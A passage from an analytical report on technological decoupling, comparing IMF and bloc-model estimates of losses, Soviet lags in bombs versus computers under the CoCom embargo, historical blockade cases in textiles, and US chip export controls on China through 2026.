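| 0.50 | 5.0% |
| 0.60 | 9.5% |
| Actual growth | 3.6% |

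The match is close, but it does not prove that the ideas came from imports. Poor regions caught up quickly in those years, and the model attributes to imported inputs any growth that added workers and capital cannot explain. Some of that growth surely came from foreign-owned factories, returning students and published research. To that extent, the model overstates the harm from losing trade alone, though a bitter political split would probably disrupt those other links too.

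### The IMF's three channels

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021) added up three kinds of loss that would result from ending trade in high-tech goods, which they define as electronics, machinery and transport equipment.

- *Less trade.* Exporters lose customers, invest less and hire fewer people, while importers pay more.
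- *Misallocation.* Countries move workers and capital into industries where they are less efficient, to replace goods they used to import.
- *Less knowledge.* Foreign research stops raising productivity at home.

Cerdeiro and colleagues estimated how much countries gain from foreign research, using research spending and patent citations, which indicate how much of one country's research is accessible to another. Between 2000 and 2013, research in the other leading countries added about 0.4–0.5 percentage points a year to each leading country's growth in output per worker. The United States contributed the most. China contributed more than any of the traditional European leaders, even after Cerdeiro and colleagues marked down its research spending because it had led to relatively few international patents.

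They then simulated three splits: China against the United States, China against the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and a three-way split between China, the United States and Germany. Each split has two versions, one in which other countries trade freely with all sides and one in which they must join the side they trade with most.

Many economies lose around 5% of GDP, and China usually loses the most. China's worst case is a break with the OECD in which every other country must choose a side, because only four of them, all small, trade more with China than with the OECD. Some countries outside the break gain if they can trade with both sides. Japan gains slightly from a break between China and the United States, but loses if it has to side with China, its larger trading partner.

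The IMF study and the bloc model disagree most about the knowledge channel. In the IMF study, by Cerdeiro and colleagues, this channel accounts for a large part of the American loss. If only the United States and China separate, the United States loses almost as much through this channel as China does, and if other countries have to take sides, it loses more. In the bloc model, by Góes and Bekkers, the West loses almost no innovation. The IMF study uses research spending, which is high in China, while the bloc model uses average productivity, which was still low there. Research is probably the better guide to the technological frontier, since a country can do excellent research in a few fields long before its average factory catches up.

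The IMF figures also depend on an assumption about how quickly a country can replace lost knowledge, which is what we would like to find out. Cerdeiro and colleagues set the lost knowledge flows to zero for eight years, then let productivity growth return to normal over three years as the blocs settle into new relationships. If a lost partner had been adding 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, the permanent loss would be about 2% of output. If the adjustment began after 16 years instead of eight, the loss would be about 3.5%.

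### From lost income to lost years

A loss of income can be expressed as a delay. An economy growing by 4% a year that loses 12% of its income reaches a given income level about three years late. For one growing by 2%, a 4% loss means a delay of about two years. These figures describe average living standards, and the delay in a particular field's best technology may be longer or shorter. People can become poorer because the same phones cost more, even while phones keep improving as fast as ever. A country's best chips could also fall five years behind with little effect on its GDP at first, because most of the economy doesn't use them.

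Neither model includes the link between sales and research. In Góes and Bekkers's model, the arrival rate of original ideas grows by 1.18% a year regardless of how many customers firms have, and Cerdeiro and colleagues don't let research budgets shrink with the market. Including this link would make the losses larger. Both models also leave out possible government responses, such as paying for research to replace foreign technology, which could make the losses smaller. The net effect would differ between industries. A chip designer with strong demand at home may be barely affected by a closed border, while a toolmaker that relied on foreign buyers may need public money to keep its research going.

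## Why embargoed states built bombs but fell behind in computers

The Soviet Union spent four decades under a Western embargo on advanced technology. In that time it tested nuclear weapons within a few years of the United States and put the first satellite into orbit. But its computers were seven or eight years behind American ones in the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s the gap was growing. Isolation alone cannot explain both results, because the restrictions were much the same in each field.

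### An embargo with gaps

In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members came to include Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and each government used its own laws to restrict their sale to the Soviet Union, its East European allies and China. A member could ask for an exception, but any other member could veto it. CoCom operated without a treaty until it ended in 1994.

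The embargo left the Soviet Union far from isolated. Soviet engineers read Western journals, bought unrestricted goods and got some restricted ones through middlemen and spies. Production equipment was harder to obtain. The US Central Intelligence Agency's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) reports that CoCom rules and separate American controls had so far denied the country the technology for mass-producing integrated circuits, the chips that hold many transistors.

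### Bombs and rockets

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite | January 1958 | October 1957 | 4 months ahead |
| Missile flight over intercontinental range | November 1958 | August 1957 | 15 months ahead |

The Soviet Union had also tested a simpler hydrogen device in August 1953.

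CoCom hardly affected the first Soviet bomb, because most of the work came before it. The barrier was American and British secrecy, and Soviet spies got through it. The New York Review of Books describes how Soviet intelligence obtained a British committee's report that an atomic bomb was feasible. In 1942, during the German invasion, this report and news of a German project made Stalin think seriously about resuming nuclear research. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, later passed on a sketch of the US bomb with its main dimensions and explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports on another source inside the American programme.

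The standard history is David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the book, Soviet scientists could probably have finished a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without stolen secrets. Espionage therefore saved two or three years, cutting the lag behind the United States from six or seven years to four. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had worked on the bomb, put the saving at one or two years at most in an interview described in Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). He may have wanted to play down the spies' part, but he was right that Soviet scientists still had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves.

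Soviet physicists could use the stolen information because they already knew a great deal. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in seminars and they did the work independently. According to Holloway, Soviet nuclear research in 1939–41 had already gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for an explosive chain reaction, and Soviet scientists later developed the hydrogen bomb on their own.

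Stalin gave the Soviet bomb project little priority until the United States bombed Hiroshima, then told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." Carnegie Quarterly cites a 1950 CIA estimate that as many as 460,000 people were working on the bomb, with prisoners doing much of the manual labour. The full-scale effort took four years, compared with about three for the American one.

The foreign help in rockets came from Germany. The German V-2 missile, parts of which Soviet engineers examined in 1944, had a range of 240 km and was 15 or 20 times as powerful as any liquid-fuelled rocket they had built, according to Harrison (2000), *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*. The Americans took most of the leading German engineers, about 100 complete missiles and 14 tons of documents. The Soviet side found ten complete missiles and by the spring of 1946 employed some 1,200 German rocket specialists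 in its occupation zone. In October 1946 the Red Army forced close to 7,000 Germans, including specialists in several fields of technology and their families, onto trains to the Soviet Union, according to the foreword to Albring's *Gorodomlya Island*, a rocket scientist's memoir. Soviet engineers had an improved copy of the V-2 by 1948.

After 1947 the Germans had little influence. Most of the rocket specialists lived on an island in a lake, apart from the main Soviet design teams, and the Soviet Union built none of the missiles they designed there. Nearly all had gone home by the end of 1953, four years before the first satellite, Sputnik. Harrison argues that the Germans' special achievement was to show that a large long-range missile could be built at all. Before the war, many Soviet officials had suspected that advocates of big rockets were dreamers who wanted to explore space at the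 army's expense. In 1938 the secret police arrested Sergei Korolev, who later led the design of the rocket that launched Sputnik. Once the V-2 had flown, nobody needed to argue that big rockets were practical.

The Soviet Union led in space in 1957 partly because its bombs were bulky. Engineers built very powerful rockets to carry them, and such a rocket could also lift a satellite. The Americans took longer because they first made their bombs smaller. Harrison judges that each choice was best only in the short term. The Americans struggled for a time to lift heavy loads into space, while the Soviet Union fell behind in nuclear weapon technology.

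### From the BESM-6 to copies of IBM

Soviet scientists developed electronic computers almost as early as their Western counterparts, and factory production began in 1955, at least three years later than in the United States. The country's most powerful model in 1970 was the BESM-6, an original design from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. The CIA rated the logical design of Soviet computers as "rather good". But the BESM-6 could not run at full capacity, because it had too little memory, no magnetic disks and poor tape drives. By the end of 1970 the Moscow plant had made 32 BESM-6s.

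The Soviet Union made about 800 computers that year, compared with 16,000 in the United States. Western visitors to the factories saw workers assembling batches of 20 or so machines, with a great deal of handwork. Two machines of the same model could differ so much in their circuits that a program written for one would not run on the other. Factories offered little service, so users made their own repairs, which changed the circuits further. In the late 1960s the value of Soviet computer output grew by about 21% a year, slightly faster than in the United States, but in 1969 it was still less than 5% of the American total.

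By then the Soviet government had decided to follow the design of the IBM System/360, an American family of computers in different sizes that could run the same programs. The project, called Ryad (Russian for "series"), included several East European countries from 1969. The 360 had already succeeded in mass production, and copying it gave access to the largest collection of programs in the world. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) suggests that avoiding risk mattered even more than gaining the programs. Lebedev opposed the decision.

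Copying still took a lot of engineering. The Ryad developers learned more from IBM's documents, both published and confidential, than from the IBM machines they acquired. Soviet circuits differed from IBM's, so no Ryad computer exactly matched an IBM model. Hungarian engineers could not get a System/360 program to run on one of the smaller Ryads, but East Germany's version ran IBM's own operating system without changes.

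Production of the first Ryad family began in 1972. These machines reached users about seven or eight years after their IBM counterparts, as did the second family in the late 1970s. The lag had grown since 1955, but by this measure it then held steady, so Soviet mainframes were improving about as fast as IBM's. Copying may have helped keep the lag from growing, but it also made the lag hard to reduce, because designers had to wait for IBM to release a machine, then obtain the details and adapt them before production could start. In 1980 the CIA expected the lag to widen, leaving Soviet users in the late 1980s with machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

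The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares the dates on which similar civilian products first reached customers in the two countries.

| Technology | US lead in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 |

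These figures make the Soviet industry look more advanced than it was, because they are based on when each country delivered its first unit of a technology. Accounting for quantity and quality would add several years to the American lead, about four for mainframes. However, the CIA knew less about Soviet military computers, which may have been better than the civilian ones.

### Low output and poor materials

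A microprocessor is a computer's central processor on one chip or a few. Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. The CIA thought a Soviet team with an American microprocessor would need one to four years to work out how to copy it, so much of the delay must have come from obtaining the chip and learning to manufacture it. Soviet factories often split a processor across several simpler chips because they had trouble making a complex one. Western and Japanese firms avoided doing this for the same types of chip because it was inefficient.

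Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. From what it called fragmentary information, the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, or between 60,000 and 600,000. Such low volumes make it hard for a factory to improve. If a fault in one step ruins one chip in a thousand, engineers at a factory that makes a million chips see it about a thousand times and can trace it to a particular machine, while engineers at a factory that makes 5,000 see it about five times and may never notice a pattern. Major American manufacturers credited their high yields largely to very large production volumes, which quickly exposed the worst steps.

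A common rule of thumb in manufacturing is that unit cost falls by about 20% each time total output doubles. If that held here, a producer with a hundredth of the output would have costs 4.4 times as high, and one with a thousandth would have costs 9.2 times as high. Wellman (1989), in *A Chip in the Curtain*, quotes the director of a Soviet research institute as saying that Soviet microprocessors cost ten times as much as those made elsewhere. The similarity between the last two figures may be a coincidence, since Soviet prices did not reflect costs well. But low output and high prices would have reinforced each other, because few customers would buy chips at ten times the price.

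Buying a complete foreign factory did not always solve the problem. A Japanese firm built one in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a thin magnetic film on wires. The firm handed the plant over in December 1976. It could make 120 million bits of memory a year, or 15 megabytes, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA attributes the shortfall to poor base metals from Soviet suppliers, not to the Japanese equipment. The technology was also becoming obsolete, and the Japanese firm itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

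### What made computers harder than bombs?

The most common explanation is that a country building a bomb has a fixed goal, while a country trying to catch up in computing has to match machines that keep improving. Suppose that an isolated country works at half the leader's speed. If the leader needed four years to build a bomb, the isolated country needs eight and finishes four years late. But if the leader builds four successive computers, each taking four years, the isolated country finishes the fourth one 16 years late. Delay also does more harm in computing. A bomb that arrives four years late explodes with the same force, but if performance for a given price doubles every two years, a computer that arrives seven years late offers about an eleventh of the performance of the leader's newest one at the same price.

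But nuclear weapons improved too. The hydrogen bomb followed the atomic bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union both made their warheads smaller and their missiles more accurate. The Soviet Union fell behind in some of this, but it mattered little, because a state can deter an attack even if its weapons are not the best. The purpose of the weapons therefore changed less than the technology. Most computer users also need only a certain level of performance, but that level rises when foreign competitors and enemies get better machines.

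Production volume could also explain the difference. A country needs a few hundred bombs, which skilled people can build almost by hand, but it needs millions of chips. Supercomputers are a good test of this explanation because nobody mass-produced them. Cray, the leading American maker, delivered an average of seven a year between 1976 and 1984. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union built a similar number of Elbrus computers, five to ten a year from 1979. Yet the Elbrus was not in the same class as the first Cray, and the CIA did not expect a true Soviet supercomputer before 1985. Building only a few machines did not help, because their chips and disks came from industries that depend on mass production.

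Money can make up for some weaknesses. Soviet electronics were unreliable, so designers put three computers on each intercontinental missile where the American Minuteman had one. Individual computers failed in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that failed because of the onboard computers. Tripling the hardware is acceptable on a missile but would be absurd in a factory office. Generous funding still did not produce the supercomputer that the Soviet military badly wanted for uses such as missile defence. Wellman adds that the Soviet Union matched Western military technology only through all-out efforts on selected projects. Such efforts take the best people and materials from other work, so a country cannot make them in every field at once.

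The remaining explanation is the supply chain, which fits the Yerevan factory and the missing supercomputer well. A bomb project also needs many new industries, from uranium mines to reactors, but the Soviet government could build those for a single customer, and the requirements changed slowly. A computer depends on pure metals, precise motors, good tape and thousands of other ordinary products, all of which have to improve every few years. Faults multiply over many steps, as they do in making chips, so a country with mediocre suppliers cannot make a good computer by doing a few steps brilliantly. Long supply chains and fast-changing requirements together seem to explain more than small numbers or unlimited budgets do.

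### China, North Korea and Cuba

China had even less help than the Soviet Union for much of the Cold War. The Soviet government refused to supply a model bomb and then withdrew its advisers in 1960, while CoCom's embargo stayed in place. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and it launched a satellite in April 1970. The step from atomic to hydrogen bomb took China 32 months, compared with more than seven years for the United States. But China kept the skills it had gained before it was cut off. Soviet advisers had already provided missiles and started work on a uranium enrichment plant, and several leading Chinese weapons scientists had trained in the United States or Europe.

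In the 2010s, over 40 years after launching its first satellite, China still fitted Russian jet engines to its best fighters, even though it needed only modest numbers and its military cared little about cost. A good jet engine needs special alloys and very exact manufacturing, and foreign makers keep improving theirs. This again suggests that embargoed states fall behind in technologies that keep advancing abroad and need highly capable suppliers.

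North Korea is poorer and more isolated than either country was. It acquired Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt, was testing its own copies by 1984 and flew an intercontinental missile in 2017, 60 years after the Soviet Union first did. That is a very long lag, but the missile still threatens the United States because the distance it must cover has not changed since 1957. North Korea still uses foreign electronics, however. Investigators found hundreds of imported components in a North Korean missile that Russia fired at Ukraine in January 2024.

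Cuba fits the pattern poorly. In the late 1980s, under an American embargo that had begun in 1962, Cuban scientists produced the first widely used vaccine against meningitis B. They had no finished product to copy, and American regulators did not approve a vaccine against that strain until 2014. The Cuban vaccine prevented about 80% of cases in a domestic trial with over 100,000 students, although later research in Brazil found that it gave young children little protection.

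An existing product to copy is therefore helpful but not necessary. Cuba had some of the other advantages. It could buy laboratory equipment from Europe and Japan, it needed a few million doses at first, and its own health service was the customer. Large foreign companies also had less reason to compete, since the disease was rare in most rich countries. Cuba's scientists were doing frontier research, but in an area where few others were making rapid progress.

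### Was central planning the real cause?

The main objection is that the Soviet Union would have fallen behind in computers even without an embargo, because of how it ran its economy. The CIA's 1985 assessment supports this view. It gives nine reasons for the lag, and the embargo is not among them. Planners could not react quickly when a design changed, so new parts ran short. Managers met production quotas at the expense of quality and gained little by taking risks on new technology. The institutes that designed the computers were separate from the factories and sometimes ignored what the factories could make. Officials also worried that people might use computers against the state.

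Wellman likewise blames the rigid Soviet system. But the CIA still thought foreign technology mattered. In 1971 it wrote that the Soviet computer industry "desperately needs" the production technology that the controls withheld. In 1985 it expected future progress to depend heavily on getting Western and Japanese hardware and software, and thought a complete foreign factory could temporarily narrow a particular gap.

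Central planning is also too broad an explanation, because the same planners built the rockets. Harrison points out that Soviet military research, unlike the civilian economy, had rival design bureaus competing to supply aircraft, tanks and guns, and an army that could insist on quality. This system broke down when a project was too expensive for several teams to attempt, or when the secret police intervened, as they did with rocket aircraft in 1938. Buyers of civilian computers could not insist on quality, so when a factory delivered a faulty machine, they repaired it themselves.

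Secrecy, one item on the CIA's list, could support either side of the argument because it was a domestic policy with the effects of isolation. It kept Soviet institutes from learning about one another's work, so they often did the same work twice. If a country has 30% of the world's researchers but they work in groups that cannot share results, each group has access to much less than 30% of the world's new ideas.

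The 1970s provide a partial test of whether isolation was the main cause of the lag, because relations improved and the Soviet Union could import much more. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes a "massive transfer of foreign technology" over the decade. These imports left the Soviet computer industry less isolated than in the 1960s, but serious difficulties remained. The second family of Ryad computers lagged about as far behind as the first. If isolation had been the main cause, we would expect more improvement. But contact with the outside world remained narrow, and the embargo still covered much of the most important equipment.

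Differences within the Soviet bloc suggest that neither the embargo nor central planning fully explains the Soviet lag in computers. Bulgaria faced the same embargo and also had a planned economy, yet it began low-volume production of a 200-megabyte disk drive about four years before the Soviet Union announced its own. Western Europe had neither central planning nor an embargo, and its computer makers also lost ground to IBM in the 1960s, so part of the Soviet lag must reflect the strength of the American industry. Measuring how much the embargo and planning added would require comparing Soviet lags with French or British ones, product by product.

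The end of the Cold War does not show whether central planning or the embargo caused the Soviet lag in computers, because planning and CoCom both disappeared within a few years. CoCom's decisions to remove products from its lists might provide better evidence. The Soviet lag in related technologies should have shrunk in the years after a removal if the embargo was important, and stayed about the same if planning was to blame. Matching removals to the dates of Soviet products would be a large task, and the removals were not random, since CoCom tended to release technologies that were already old or that the Soviet Union could already make. A market economy under a strict embargo would make the two causes easier to separate, and today's Chinese chip industry is closer to that case than the Soviet industry was.

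The two causes probably made each other worse. A country that cannot import good disk drives has to make the motors, magnetic coatings and precise bearings at home. That requires coordinating many suppliers, which Soviet planners did badly. With open trade, they could have bought the disk drives and concentrated on what they did well.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread and adopt them throughout the economy. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he argues that most assessments of national power give too much weight to innovation capacity.

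A nuclear weapon needs only one organisation to build it and another to look after it, whereas computers add little to an economy until a great many people use them. The Soviet Union was worse at spreading computers than at designing them. Of the 1,220 computer installations that the CIA had identified by 1970, 49% were in scientific research institutes and only 26% in factories and other production organisations. Scientists could write their own programs and keep an unreliable machine running, but factory and office managers usually could not, and the makers gave them little training or software. By the end of 1987 the United States had more than 38 million computers, according to Wellman, while the head of the Soviet state committee for computing was still calling for production of tens of thousands a year.

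New technology can spread slowly through an economy even without isolation or central planning. Japan led in chips and computer hardware in the 1980s, but the United States used computers in more of its economy. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, attributes this to the large number of American software engineers and computer scientists.

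Japan stayed at the frontier of chipmaking, which the Soviet Union never reached. Japanese chipmakers could sell to the whole world, so they made enough chips to find faults and pay for research, even though Japan itself made less use of computers. Soviet chipmakers had few customers at home and almost none outside the Soviet bloc.

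## Whether export controls slowed China or spurred it

Chinese chipmakers have faced tightening American export controls since 2019, and they have kept improving. Some people conclude that the controls backfired by pushing China to make what it used to buy. Others reply that China's best chips are still years behind because of the controls.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A country that can no longer import the best chips must immediately use worse ones, but the chips it makes may improve faster than before because local firms have gained customers. Controls can therefore slow a country and spur it at the same time, and the overall effect depends on how long the gain takes to outweigh the loss.

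### How denial could speed up innovation

The claim that denial speeds up innovation needs four premises:

1. *Reward.* The shortage makes a domestic substitute more profitable.
2. *Skill.* The country has people who can make the substitute.
3. *Market.* There are enough customers at home to pay for the work.
4. *Net gain.* The engineers and money do not come from projects that would have advanced the country more.

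Export controls can make domestic chips profitable or unprofitable, as an example with invented prices illustrates. A foreign AI chip costs $10,000. A domestic one does half as much work, so buyers will pay at most $5,000 for it. If it costs $7,000 to make, no firm will make it. After a ban on the foreign chip, buyers short of computing power may offer $9,000, leaving the domestic firm $2,000 a chip to spend on a better design. But if the ban also covers the machines that make chips, the firm's cost may rise to $11,000, and it would lose money on each chip. American controls cover both chips and chipmaking machines, so they both help and hurt Chinese chipmakers.

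### French cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

Britain mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century and, to keep the technology to itself, banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. According to *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015), this embargo did little to spur the French. In 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies, machines that spin several threads at once, compared with 18,000 in Britain. French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London, and French spinners blamed British competition for their troubles.

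The Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15 removed that competition from part of France. Napoleon tried to ruin British trade by shutting British goods out of continental Europe. His blockade held fairly well along the French coast and the North Sea, so northern France went from being the easiest part of the country for British exporters to reach to one of the hardest. The blockade failed in the south, where the British navy controlled the Mediterranean and an uprising opened Spain to British traders in 1808. Smugglers then brought yarn into France over the Pyrenees.

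Juhász used this reversal as a natural experiment. From shipping records, she worked out the cheapest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the blockade, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, and it rose most in the north. She then estimated, for 88 departments in 1803 and 1812,

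spindles per 1,000 people = γ · ln(distance to London) + department effect + year effect

Each spindle holds one thread, so the number of spindles measures how much a mill can produce. The estimate of γ is 33, which means that doubling a department's distance from London was associated with about 23 more spindles per 1,000 people. Juhász found no such pattern in wool spinning or leather tanning, which traded less with Britain, so the general upheaval of war is unlikely to explain the result.

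Total spinning capacity in the French Empire grew from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. Before the wars, the largest spinning departments were around Lyon. By 1812 they were on the Channel coast, while capacity shrank and modern mills went bankrupt in departments near the Spanish border. The gains in the north lasted. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. In the published version, Juhász (2018) found that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

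The French case supports the reward premise, but the reward came from protection against British yarn, not from Britain's ban on exporting machines, which had been in place all along. France also had plenty of skilled help from abroad. Before the wars, its government had paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, and mill owners had recruited British engineers and workers. The machines were also simple. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most French mills in this period probably still ran by hand.

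The blockade also did not move France to the frontier. Better-protected departments added more machines, but the share of newer types did not rise faster there than elsewhere. American Economic Association (2017) quotes Juhász as warning that arguments for protecting young industries "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". China is behind the frontier in chips, so the argument could apply to it, but the French result is about catching up with known machines, not inventing better ones.

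### British inventors during the cotton famine

Britain's machine builders were at the technological frontier when the American Civil War caused a cotton shortage. In 1860 the American South supplied 77% of Britain's cotton and India 17%. After the war began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and British mills turned to Indian cotton. Machines built for American cotton handled it badly because it was dirtier, its fibres were shorter and its seeds were hard to remove. British output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

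Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 kinds of technology for preparing and spinning fibre. Three of them dealt with the special problems of Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres; and the parts of carding machines that remove dirt. Before the American Civil War these made up 4–6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867. Relative to the other 19 kinds, patents for the three roughly tripled.

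The inventions reached the factories quickly. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, seems to have made no gins before the war and then went through four designs in four years. It also took orders to alter more than 1,000 carding machines that mills already owned.

Hanlon estimates the benefit from the amount of cotton that mills wasted. In 1862 they lost about 22% of Indian cotton by weight, compared with 9.6% of other cotton. By 1866–68 the loss on Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%, which closed between a third and just over half of the gap. The estimate is rough because Hanlon attributes the whole rise in waste between 1860 and 1862 to Indian cotton. But prices also suggest that mills had learned to use Indian cotton better. In the published version, Hanlon (2015) reports that its price recovered relative to that of American cotton even though it had become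 relatively more plentiful.

Britain met the conditions for reward, skill and market. Textile inventions made up over 11% of all British patents, and mills across the country needed the new machines. Inventors also had reason to expect the cotton shortage to last, since many observers doubted that the American South could produce as much cotton without slavery. Fewer would have worked on new machines if they had expected the old supply to return within a year.

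The evidence for a net gain is weaker. Patents for other spinning technologies and for weaving did not rise, so the shortage mainly changed what people invented. Hanlon's data cannot show what the same inventors would otherwise have done. British industry also spent those years learning to use a worse material, and at the end Indian cotton still produced more waste than American cotton.

Chinese chipmakers, who cannot buy EUV machines, are doing something similar by printing fine patterns with DUV machines. They already have the inferior tool and can learn to use it better. Making an EUV machine is much harder, and neither cotton case involved a comparable task.

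### Seven years of American controls

The table lists the main American measures. It draws on *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026), *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) and, for 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher).

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to Huawei |
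| 2020 | The rule extends to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools |
| October 2022 | Controls cover advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support for all of China |
| 2023 and 2024 | Further rounds of tightening |
| April 2025 | The government halts sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules |
| July 2025 | The government lets H20 sales resume |
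| January 2026 | Nvidia can apply to sell the much faster H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers data centres outside China that serve Chinese firms |

The January 2026 rule was a large concession. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that it cut the performance gap between controlled and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They also find that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips in a common form of AI arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip permitted for export to China was about 6.5 years behind Nvidia's best under the old rules, and is about 2.6 years behind under the new ones. These gaps are per chip, and a buyer can partly make up for slower chips by using more of them.

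Beijing has responded to the controls with money and barriers of its own. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* that Xi Jinping visited the starting point of the Communist army's Long March in May 2019 and announced a "new Long March", a lasting effort to depend less on foreign technology. The government has since added a national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, nearly $50 billion. It has also used its control of rare earths as a counter-threat.

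China hardly took up the American offer of H200 chips at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that an American official told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes Beijing's reluctance to a wish to build demand for Chinese chips.

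Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The halt was announced a day after a new American rule on data centres abroad.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese firms can also get American computing power without a licensed sale, by smuggling chips or renting them in other countries. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believes computers with Nvidia chips "are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

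Much of Jensen Huang's Senate hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips but had not found proof, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is also investigating. The testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but not how many chips are involved.

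Renting computers abroad may matter more, since a Chinese company can train a model on a computer in Malaysia without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The November rule is meant to stop this by bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). The US Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, issued it. It takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). A separate provision covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some companies based in the United States (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026).

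Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. This is at best a loose upper limit on Chinese renting abroad, because it may include customers with no ties to China who dislike the paperwork. But licensed sales to China at the third-quarter rate would have come to less than $10 billion a year, so Chinese firms were probably getting more Nvidia computing power abroad than through licensed sales at home.

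Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained, possibly in data centres abroad, on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. The report does not describe these signs, so it is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

Smuggling and renting chips make the controls less effective, but they should also reduce the pressure on China to develop its own. In southern France, mills closed when British yarn kept coming in from Spain. A Chinese AI company that can rent Nvidia chips in Singapore has less reason to buy Huawei's and put up with their faults. If the November rule works, it will slow Chinese AI developers and send more customers to Chinese chipmakers.

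### Which Chinese advances are real?

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs often mix up what a company has announced, what it makes in quantity, and what can compete with foreign products.

| Technology | Announced | Produced by late 2026 | Competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor (Kirin 9030 Pro) | Late 2025 | Yes, in Huawei phones | About three years behind |
| Immersion DUV machine | About 20 machines in 2027 | About 5 planned for 2026 | Unproven |
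| High-bandwidth memory (HBM3) | Mass production in 2026 | Not yet in volume | No |
| EUV light source | On the market in 3–5 years | Prototype | No |

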